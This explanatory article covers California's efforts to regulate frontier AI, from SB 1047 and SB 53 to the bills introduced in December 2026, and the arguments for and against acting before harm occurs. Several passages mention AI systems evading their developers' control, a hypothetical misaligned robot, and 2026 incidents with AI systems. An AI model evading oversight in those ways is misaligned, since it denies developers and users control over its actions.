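# Should the California Legislature Regulate Frontier AI Before Harm Occurs?

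## Frontier AI models and the California bills since 2023

Since 2023, members of the California Legislature have tried repeatedly to regulate the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the most ambitious of the early bills in 2024 and signed a narrower one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in 2025. Lawmakers introduced several stricter bills on 7 December 2026. These bills are all proactive legislation, meaning they aim to prevent harm that has not yet occurred on the scale their supporters fear. Supporters have in mind very large harms, such as a biological weapon built with an AI model's help or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. AI researchers, AI companies and California Democrats disagree among themselves about whether a state should write rules for such events in advance.

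### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. One such model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a letter because its developer trained it on a very broad mass of data instead of building it for a single task. Training is the long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Because the leading edge keeps moving and companies need to know whether the law applies to them, SB 53 sets a numerical threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers foundation models, broad models that developers can adapt to many uses, if their training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to complete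 that many.

A number like this is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. Its appeal is mostly practical, because a developer can estimate a model's training computation in advance but can't learn what the model can do until it has been built and tested. Models trained with more computation have also tended to be more capable. In 2023, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited analyses in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* which found that the effective computation behind the largest systems had doubled roughly every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade, or grown more than tenfold a year. The cost of building the most advanced systems had risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars over the same period, so a high threshold leaves out nearly every university laboratory and small company.

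Computation is only a stand-in for danger, however. If training methods improve, a model below the threshold may match one above it, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold may cover models that worry nobody. Drafters have tried to account for these changes. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes how Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million and would have had a state agency update the compute figure over time. SB 53 gives the executive branch less discretion, since the California Department of Technology may recommend new definitions but only the Legislature can adopt them.

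SB 53 also sorts companies by size. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains frontier models and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is a debatable measure because an AI company can spend enormous sums before it earns much. Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), one of the December 2026 bills, instead counts a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A well-funded company with few customers would face the heavier duties under the spending test but not under the revenue test.

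SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition covers harm that may never occur. The law separately lists critical safety incidents, which a developer must report to the state once they happen.

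### Why the argument is happening in California

Most of the companies that such a law would reach are in California. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there. Wiener's office counted 35 of the top 50 in 2023 but did not specify private companies, so the two counts may use different kinds of lists, and the difference is poor evidence that companies have left. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are headquartered in Silicon Valley.

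California's rules therefore affect AI development and policy outside the state. A developer that changes how it tests a model to comply with California law will usually sell the same model in other states. Other legislatures also copy California's bills. The Future of Privacy Forum traces New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act to SB 1047, and Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Supporters of state action consider this reach an advantage, particularly while Congress has passed no comparable law, but it also means that a mistake in a California law can do more damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and they and their trade associations predicted that it would make both California and the United States less competitive.

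### Timeline

- September 2023: Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, unveils SB 294, a framework for safety testing and disclosure by developers of the most advanced models. It is an "intent bill", a text that cannot move through the normal process at that point in the year and that lawmakers use to draw out comments.
- 2024: Wiener's full bill, SB 1047, would require safety protocols and a shutdown capability for the largest models. Both houses pass it and Newsom vetoes it.
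- June 2025: A group of AI researchers and other experts, which Newsom convened in 2024, publishes its report on guardrails for frontier AI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a law built mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* records.
- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813, which lets the state approve independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. On 18 September, after a run of incidents with AI systems, the governor orders state agencies to put the new audit laws into effect and to study stronger ones, thereby reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.
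- 7 December 2026: On the first day of the new session lawmakers introduce AB 1, SB 11, SB 13 and SB 27, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *RTFB*. They range from additions to SB 53 to what CBS News, in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, called "speed limits" and, in the package that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) covered, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

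### How a California bill becomes law

The Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80, and sits in two-year sessions. Bills that begin in the Senate are labeled "SB" and those that begin in the Assembly "AB". The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes the usual route. A legislator takes an idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts the bill, and the legislator then introduces it. No one can act on the bill for 30 days unless the house waives the rule. The Rules Committee sends it to a policy committee for its subject, and it also goes to a fiscal committee if it would cost the state money. Each committee hears the author and any witnesses, then can pass the bill, amend it, vote it down or place it in the suspense file.

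A bill that survives goes to the floor of its own house, where an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. It then goes through new committees and another floor vote in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. If it refuses, three senators and three Assembly members try to settle on a common version, which both houses then vote on. The final text must be public for at least 72 hours before a vote, under the rules in the California State Assembly's *The Life Cycle of Legislation* (2021).

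The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or do nothing and let it become law. The governor normally has 12 days to decide, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, but gets longer for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto within 60 days. The California Budget & Policy Center describes overrides as extremely rare, so the governor's view of a contested bill is close to decisive.

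Most new laws take effect on the following 1 January. The state constitution makes exceptions, including budget appropriations and urgency statutes, which take effect immediately (Micheli, 2025). An urgency bill must concern public peace, health or safety and needs a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. A bill can also set its own start date.

McCormick (2026) argued in *The Clock Starts Monday* that legislative deadlines often decide a bill's fate long before a vote. Under the California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026), legislators had until 20 February to introduce bills, until 29 May to get them through the first house and until 31 August to get them through the second. Newsom then had until 30 September to act on the last of them. A bill that stalls in the first year of a session can still come back, since in 2026 each house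 had until 31 January to pass its own bills from the year before.

Unless a house waives the 30-day wait, the bills introduced in December 2026 cannot have a committee hearing before about 7 January 2027. The session starts in earnest on 4 January, as White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will sign or veto the bills that pass. Any that pass in 2027 as ordinary bills would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost thirteen months after their introduction. Moses (2026) concluded in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that any measure meant to work within six to twelve months needs an urgency clause, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers.

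How much the delay matters depends on how soon one expects danger. Mowshowitz, who supports both AB 1 and SB 27, thinks that recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could be less than a year away. If it is that close, a statute passed on the ordinary timetable would arrive after the development it was meant to govern. Committee delay matters little to someone who expects the danger in ten years, or never.

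### Three questions that the debate merges

People who argue over these bills are often answering different questions. One is whether frontier models pose a large-scale risk that calls for a new law. Much of the disagreement there concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Another question is when to legislate. A person who believes the risk is real may still want to wait, because a rule written before the risk is understood may target the wrong thing. Others may want a rule now even if they think a disaster is unlikely, because a disaster could not be undone. A third question is who should legislate. Someone alarmed enough to want binding rules immediately may still think the California Legislature is the wrong body to write them.

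Kohler described a similar division in September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision. According to Kohler, the two sides disagreed about whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk, whether the federal government was likely to act in time, and whether regulating misuse would work better than regulating development. The possibility that society would knowingly accept some catastrophic risk for AI's benefits underlay these disagreements. The main positions on these questions are as follows.

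| Position | Is there a problem that calls for a new law? | Should the law come before the harm? | Should California pass it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-problem position | No, not now | The question does not arise | No |
| Evidence-first position | Perhaps | Binding rules should wait for better evidence | Undecided until the evidence is better |
| Support for proactive legislation | Yes, or likely enough to act on | Yes | Yes, at least until Congress acts |
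| Objection to a particular bill | Often yes | Possibly, with a different design | Possibly, with a different bill |
| Preference for federal rules | Often yes | Often yes | No, Congress should |

Participants in the debate rarely fit a single row of the table. OpenAI joined the other developers in objecting to the design of SB 1047, which regulated how companies develop models more than how people use them. It also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to the bill's likely effect on academic research and on open models, which outsiders can download and modify. Her objection leaves open whether she would accept a different bill. Anthropic gave SB 1047 measured support after suggesting amendments, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed it. Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he would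 welcome a strong federal law as a replacement. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law "federal preemption", a term unrelated to acting before harm occurs.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, is the hardest to classify. She called its requirements premature because the science of AI safety was underdeveloped, an evidence-first argument that better science could in principle answer. She also called the risks the bill targeted hypothetical and contrasted them with demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. That argument comes closer to denying that there is a catastrophic problem to solve, though it is not an objection to AI regulation as such.

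## The view that there is no problem to solve

People have different reasons for thinking there is no problem to solve. Some believe that no model can do what lawmakers fear. Others believe that a model adds little to what a determined attacker could already do. Others believe that harm arises only when somebody uses a model, and that existing law already covers it. Still others argue that estimates of the odds of catastrophe are too unreliable to base a law on.

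Few people make all four arguments, and the people who make them object to different things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, denies the risk itself. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 was unnecessary and badly written. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whose essays make much of the case for this view, accept some of the risks and favor some regulation.

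No single argument covers every harm on SB 53's list. Doubts about an AI takeover do not address concerns about bioweapons, and criminal law is poorly suited to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user set. The case that California needs no new law therefore has to combine arguments that are not always consistent with each other.

### No model can do the feared things

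LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction*, in Korean). He argued that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated, and that it understands the physical world too poorly to predict what will happen next in it. He also argued that a superhuman system cannot appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually, field by field. If he is right, people will see a dangerous capability coming and can respond when it arrives.

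LeCun had made a similar argument in September 2024, after more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that he thought many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience and their overestimates of their employers' lead.

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026 he called warnings of existential risk "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century.

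The trade association NetChoice applied the argument to misuse in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). The letter called the bill's target harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. It also quoted academic research which found that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat.

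The observation about mass casualties was correct, but it would also have been correct the day before a first attack. The research finding was irrelevant because the letter was about people who might use models to build weapons, and a model can help them without learning anything on its own.

LeCun's case is more careful, but its weak point is the exception he made for software. A large cyberattack is mostly a software problem, and SB 53's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human intervention. LeCun's own account of what AI can do therefore gives reason to doubt the risk of a takeover, and perhaps of a biological weapon, but not of a cyberattack. He also said that AI development would be safer than building a jet once proper safety standards existed. He may have meant voluntary standards, but governments write and enforce the standards for jets, so the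 comparison is odd support for having no law.

His claim about gradual progress is a forecast, and other forecasters reject it. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI progress faces strict speed limits. Constantin noted that one passage of the European Union's AI Act names loss of control alongside the engineering risks that Ng considers more important. European lawmakers evidently thought the risk worth naming, but their judgment is not evidence of what models can do.

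The models' behavior would be better evidence. The argument would be much weaker if a model broke into defended networks from start to finish with little expert steering, or evaded its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it, which is why the 2026 incidents matter to the debate. A chatbot that only talks about escaping would be very weak evidence. A large jump in dangerous capability that tests on the previous model had not predicted would count against LeCun's premise that progress is gradual.

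### The marginal risk is small

A model can be capable of helping an attacker without making an attack much more likely. Marginal risk is the difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk = P(harm if the model is available) − P(harm if it is not)

Suppose a group has a 2 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it also has an AI model. The model's marginal risk is 1 in 1,000. Testing only whether the model can answer questions about pathogens measures neither probability.

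Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to bioweapons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that bioterrorists would probably find some use for language models, as people do in most fields. But they wrote that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, so bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. In a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill learned by doing. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. Those defenses work equally well whether the attacker learned from a model, a website or a university course.

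Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about hacking. Programmers have long had automated tools for finding security flaws, including fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until something breaks. These tools have been "superhuman" for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders gained from them because they had deeper access to the systems they tested. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI might upset the balance between attack and defense again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

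Representative Zoe Lofgren brought the marginal-risk literature into the California debate. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, citing a paper on open models by Kapoor and others. She also cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had recommended monitoring open models for the time being instead of restricting them.

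But Lofgren's two main points weaken each other. She complained that the science was underdeveloped, including the tests themselves, since developers had no standardized way to establish whether a system could cause a "critical harm". If the tests are that poor, a lack of evidence from them is only weak reassurance. Poor tests do support her request for further study, and she never asked lawmakers to leave AI alone. She supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, both of which reappeared in SB 53. After the veto, she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the matter.

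The best reply is that the attacker may already be an expert. AI Frontiers' *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI* (2026) points out that most studies test whether models help novices, although experts with AI assistance could be far more dangerous. A trained biologist often already has a laboratory and practical skill, so the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are lower. The biologist may lack only a specialist's advice on one difficult step. A model that can explain why an experiment failed also supplies some of the know-how that a public document leaves out.

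If regulators compare each new model with one released a few months earlier, every increase may look small even as the total becomes large. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet before language models, avoids this.

Of the four arguments, this one is the easiest to test. Researchers can randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and compare how many complete the difficult steps of a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. A large advantage for the group with the model would count against the argument, particularly if the participants were trained biologists and the steps were practical. Finding no advantage among novices would support the argument only for novices. In cybersecurity, a run of successful attacks by people who could not have managed them before would also count against the argument.

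### Existing law already covers the harm

In an August 2024 article for Time, Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, another general-purpose technology, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will build the bomb, he wrote, so it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. As examples, he cited a Senate bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography and federal guidance on fake product reviews, both of which address particular uses of AI regardless of the model.

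Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, added that the worst applications were already crimes. The firm's letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) cited federal statutes against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Ramaswamy argued that a law repeating these prohibitions for AI would add little benefit, and he described SB 1047's benefits to California as essentially nil. He allowed that AI regulation might be warranted if it focused on bad outcomes. Most of the letter, though, is about the bill's thresholds, penalties and vague terms.

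Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter that about 140 AI start-ups also signed. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), the signers wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". They also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called that "categorically false", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. The warning was based on the bill's penalty for perjury, which Ramaswamy himself acknowledged requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts. Lawmakers later dropped the criminal provision, as Ng mentioned in his article.

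Narayanan and Kapoor make a technical version of the argument, using the example of an attacker who has a model write a phishing email to trick someone into giving up a password. The model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, because the difference depends on what the attacker does with it. The defenses that work are email filters, browser warnings and staff training. LeCun said in Seoul that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such training extremely brittle and doubt that anyone can fix it, so a skeptic cannot consistently rely on both arguments.

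Supporters of SB 1047 answered that developers' choices affect the danger. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argued that developers bear some responsibility for what they create, even when they did not intend the result. It said that developers were already testing their systems voluntarily, but that commercial pressure could lead them to cut corners, and a careful company would be at a disadvantage against a careless one. Criminal law does not reduce that pressure, because it applies to the attacker.

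Criminal law has other limits. The threat of prison may not deter a person who is ready to commit mass murder, and a conviction cannot undo the deaths. The laws Ramaswamy cited are aimed at people who build weapons or break into computers. In a loss-of-control case, where a system does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

Civil lawsuits could fill part of the gap, but Ramaswamy's own account makes this less certain. He argued that SB 1047 would create new liability because existing tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, applies to software developers only to a limited extent. A contract usually governs the software and tends to bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. Victims of physical injury could still sue, but businesses that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack that hurt nobody would find it harder,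 even though SB 53 counts that kind of event as catastrophic.

Ng's analogy also depends on the component he chose. Governments control enriched uranium as well as nuclear bombs, even though uranium has civilian uses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nuclear controls work because uranium is a physical bottleneck. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that adversaries can match the leading models within months. If they are right, AI will be difficult to control at the source, but that does not show that existing law is adequate.

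A case of serious harm that no existing law covered would count against this argument. So would proof that a developer knew about a serious danger and could legally keep quiet about it. If courts routinely held developers and users to account under ordinary law, the argument would be stronger than it was in 2024, when its proponents had statutes to cite but few AI cases.

### Estimates of catastrophe are too unreliable

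Narayanan and Kapoor developed the fourth argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who rely on a probability must therefore be able to justify it to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor spend the rest of the essay arguing that nobody can do this for the probability of human extinction by AI.

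An insurer estimates the chance of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. No comparable theory connects AI research to extinction. Estimates of that risk therefore rest on personal judgment, which the essay describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

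Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%.

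A good track record does not solve the problem either, as a calculation by Narayanan and Kapoor shows. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event whose true chance is one in a million. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. G errs only on events with probabilities below its floor, ε = 0.01, and these make up a fraction ε of the total. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, each error worsens G's score by an amount proportional to ε. G's average disadvantage is therefore proportional to ε², or about 1 in 10,000. Random variation in the scores hides a difference this small until each forecaster has answered around a hundred million questions.

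That figure applies if F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the random variation would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the same assumptions. No forecasting tournament comes close to that number either, so forecasters can still exaggerate very rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from their records.

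Anyone who accepts this argument has to reject very low estimates of the risk as well as high ones. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is about 300,000 times smaller than the AI experts' median, and it isn't based on a better reference class.

The best short reply to the essay, from a reader's comment under it, is that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is itself a judgment about probabilities that nobody can measure. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

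Another reply is that California's law does not depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk is far lower, and events of that size have happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe how early internet worms, programs that copied themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars in damage. Estimates of the risk of a comparable AI-assisted attack would still be rough, but analysts could start from those precedents. The argument is much stronger against halting AI development because of the chance of extinction than against a reporting rule for billion-dollar accidents.

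This view would become weaker if forecasters built a good record of predicting smaller AI harms, such as the number and cost of incidents in a given year, or if people whose estimates began far apart moved closer together as evidence came in. A series of near misses would also weaken it, since they could help forecasters estimate the risk of larger AI harms, as small asteroid impacts do for larger ones.

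### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's separate arguments rest on a general view of how technology changes society. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies, and they expect its effects to arrive over decades. The term does not mean minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. They presented this view as their median expectation and acknowledged that they could be wrong.

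People who hold this view mainly cite the delay between an invention and its widespread use. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, and other organizations then have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Electric generators had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the new power source. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

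Safety concerns slow adoption further. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Experiences like this make organizations cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. For example, a company would stop using a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, long before considering it for running a factory.

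"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help determine whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurement settled the matter. The paper therefore argues that governments should put reducing the uncertainty ahead of drastic action. The AI Futures Project objects to setting a category of risk aside in this way. The analogy is also flawed because the asteroid stayed the same while astronomers measured it. AI companies keep building new systems, so a reassuring result about one model may not apply to its successor.

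In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged an important limit to their view, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual changes in employment, and perhaps fewer accidents in hospitals and power plants, but it does not protect against a criminal who downloads a capable model. For misuse, they rely on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks.

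Resilience as they describe it includes a good deal of regulation. They favor transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, whistleblower protections and early warning systems. They think these would help whichever view of AI turns out to be correct. SB 53 contains versions of the first three. They oppose licenses for building models and bans on releasing open ones, because such rules concentrate power in a few companies and become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

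Narayanan and Kapoor also set out a test for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. An ordinary California bill goes through two houses and a governor, so it does not bypass the normal process. A moratorium on self-improving AI would still need a strong justification because of the other two features. Narayanan and Kapoor thus apply the no-problem position to restrictions on development, but not to every law about frontier models.

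### Who holds the view in late 2026

LeCun and Ng have not softened their views. Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that LeCun also considered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued part of the same case. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander relayed Pinker's description of his own contribution as mainly reasonable arguments for why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the topic "dishonorable" but agreed to respond to the arguments. Pinker (2026) went on to distinguish AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

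Someone can reject predictions of extinction and still see a problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He dismissed the idea that humanity might be gone within five years, but wrote that AI was already causing harm and carried many real risks. He thought constant talk of the end of the world had made those risks harder to deal with. After the 2024 veto, Ng made a similar argument in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, calling for regulation based on science instead of science fiction and for work on AI's real risks.

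Several skeptics now focus more on motives. Ng said in September 2026 that the industry was stoking fear to get publicity and shape regulation, as he thought it had earlier in the boom. He was responding to a wave of alarm that began when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin wrote that her publication's reporting had found imitation among the people who joined in, but no coordination. In December the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that AI companies profit from panics. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage'*, described the events behind Tufekci's essay: a false rumor spread that AI had broken a widely used form of encryption, Amodei called for more regulation, and Anthropic's share price jumped.

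A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its warnings against other evidence, but it does not make them false. It also does little to explain the SB 1047 debate, since Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill and that many opposed it. The skeptics also have financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies when Ramaswamy wrote his letter.

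President Donald Trump is the most powerful person to have dismissed the risk, and his statements have changed the most. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A day later, Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) described him as resisting calls for a slowdown and lashing out at Anthropic. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

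Trump's view of AI's risks has changed more than his view of regulation. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Someone who thinks AI has dangers to manage can't oppose regulation by denying that they exist, and has to argue instead about the burdens rules would impose or who should write them. For California, Trump's opposition to regulation matters more than his opinion of the risk, because his administration may try to displace the state's laws.

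## The case for legislating before harm occurs

Senator Scott Wiener, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the groups that sponsored SB 1047 argued that some of the harms they feared could never be undone, that AI companies profit from speed, and that nobody could enforce the companies' safety promises. They also argued that lawmakers have to begin well before the danger arrives because laws take so long to pass and take effect.

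### Irreversible harm and slow lawmaking

Lawmakers usually respond to a dangerous product after it has hurt people. Investigators work out what went wrong, the legislature passes a rule, and courts award compensation. This works tolerably well if the first injuries are few and money can make up for part of the loss, but badly if the first serious event kills thousands of people. In a 2023 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, called this way of regulating "unacceptably dangerous" for advanced AI.

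The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted a similar argument from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, in its June analysis of SB 1047. The center observed that AI improves faster than governments make policy, and that the abilities of the most advanced systems soon spread beyond the few companies that first have them. It also thought that nobody could reliably predict which tasks a new system could perform. It concluded that regulation would almost certainly come too late if lawmakers waited for concrete harm.

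Unpredictability also makes it harder to write a good rule in advance. Supporters answered that lawmakers could require companies to look for danger without specifying every danger themselves. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center advised on the 2023 framework, thought AI companies could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for spotting early warning signs and reacting to them. Such a rule imposes little burden if no warning sign appears, but somebody still has to know which signs to look for.

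SB 1047's timetable supports the worry about delay. Wiener published his framework in September 2023. The resulting bill would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, but its main fines would have applied only to violations from 1 January 2026, more than 27 months after Wiener began. Developers could have built models covered by the bill before then. Its threshold was about ten times the computation used to train the most advanced models of June 2024. At the growth rate that Wiener's office had cited, a doubling every 3.4 months, developers would have closed that gap in about eleven months (3.4 × log₂10 ≈ 11.3). Even with a doubling every five months, they would have reached the threshold before the fines applied.

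The argument from irreversibility applies to only some of the harms in SB 1047. The bill covered mass casualties but also damage of at least $500 million, and courts or insurers can in principle compensate victims for financial losses. The case for legislating before harm occurs is therefore much stronger for an engineered pathogen than for an expensive cyberattack. The argument also assumes that lawmakers would have no smaller accidents to learn from before the first disaster. If smaller accidents do come first, a legislature that responds promptly may still act early enough to prevent it.

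An open model can be released long before it causes harm, and the release is irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. For an open model, the last check the developer can be sure of making is the one before release.

### Incentives and voluntary promises

The Assembly committee opened its analysis with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that current and former employees of frontier AI companies published in June 2024. The employees wrote that their companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures were not enough to change this. They asked the companies to commit to more openness. The letter did not connect this warning to SB 1047, as the committee did, but industry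 employees urged Newsom to sign the bill that September.

Employees are good witnesses on this subject because they can see whether companies set aside safety work to meet deadlines. Their jobs help them less in judging whether a future model could cause a catastrophe. The letter is therefore better evidence that companies need outside oversight than that the danger is large.

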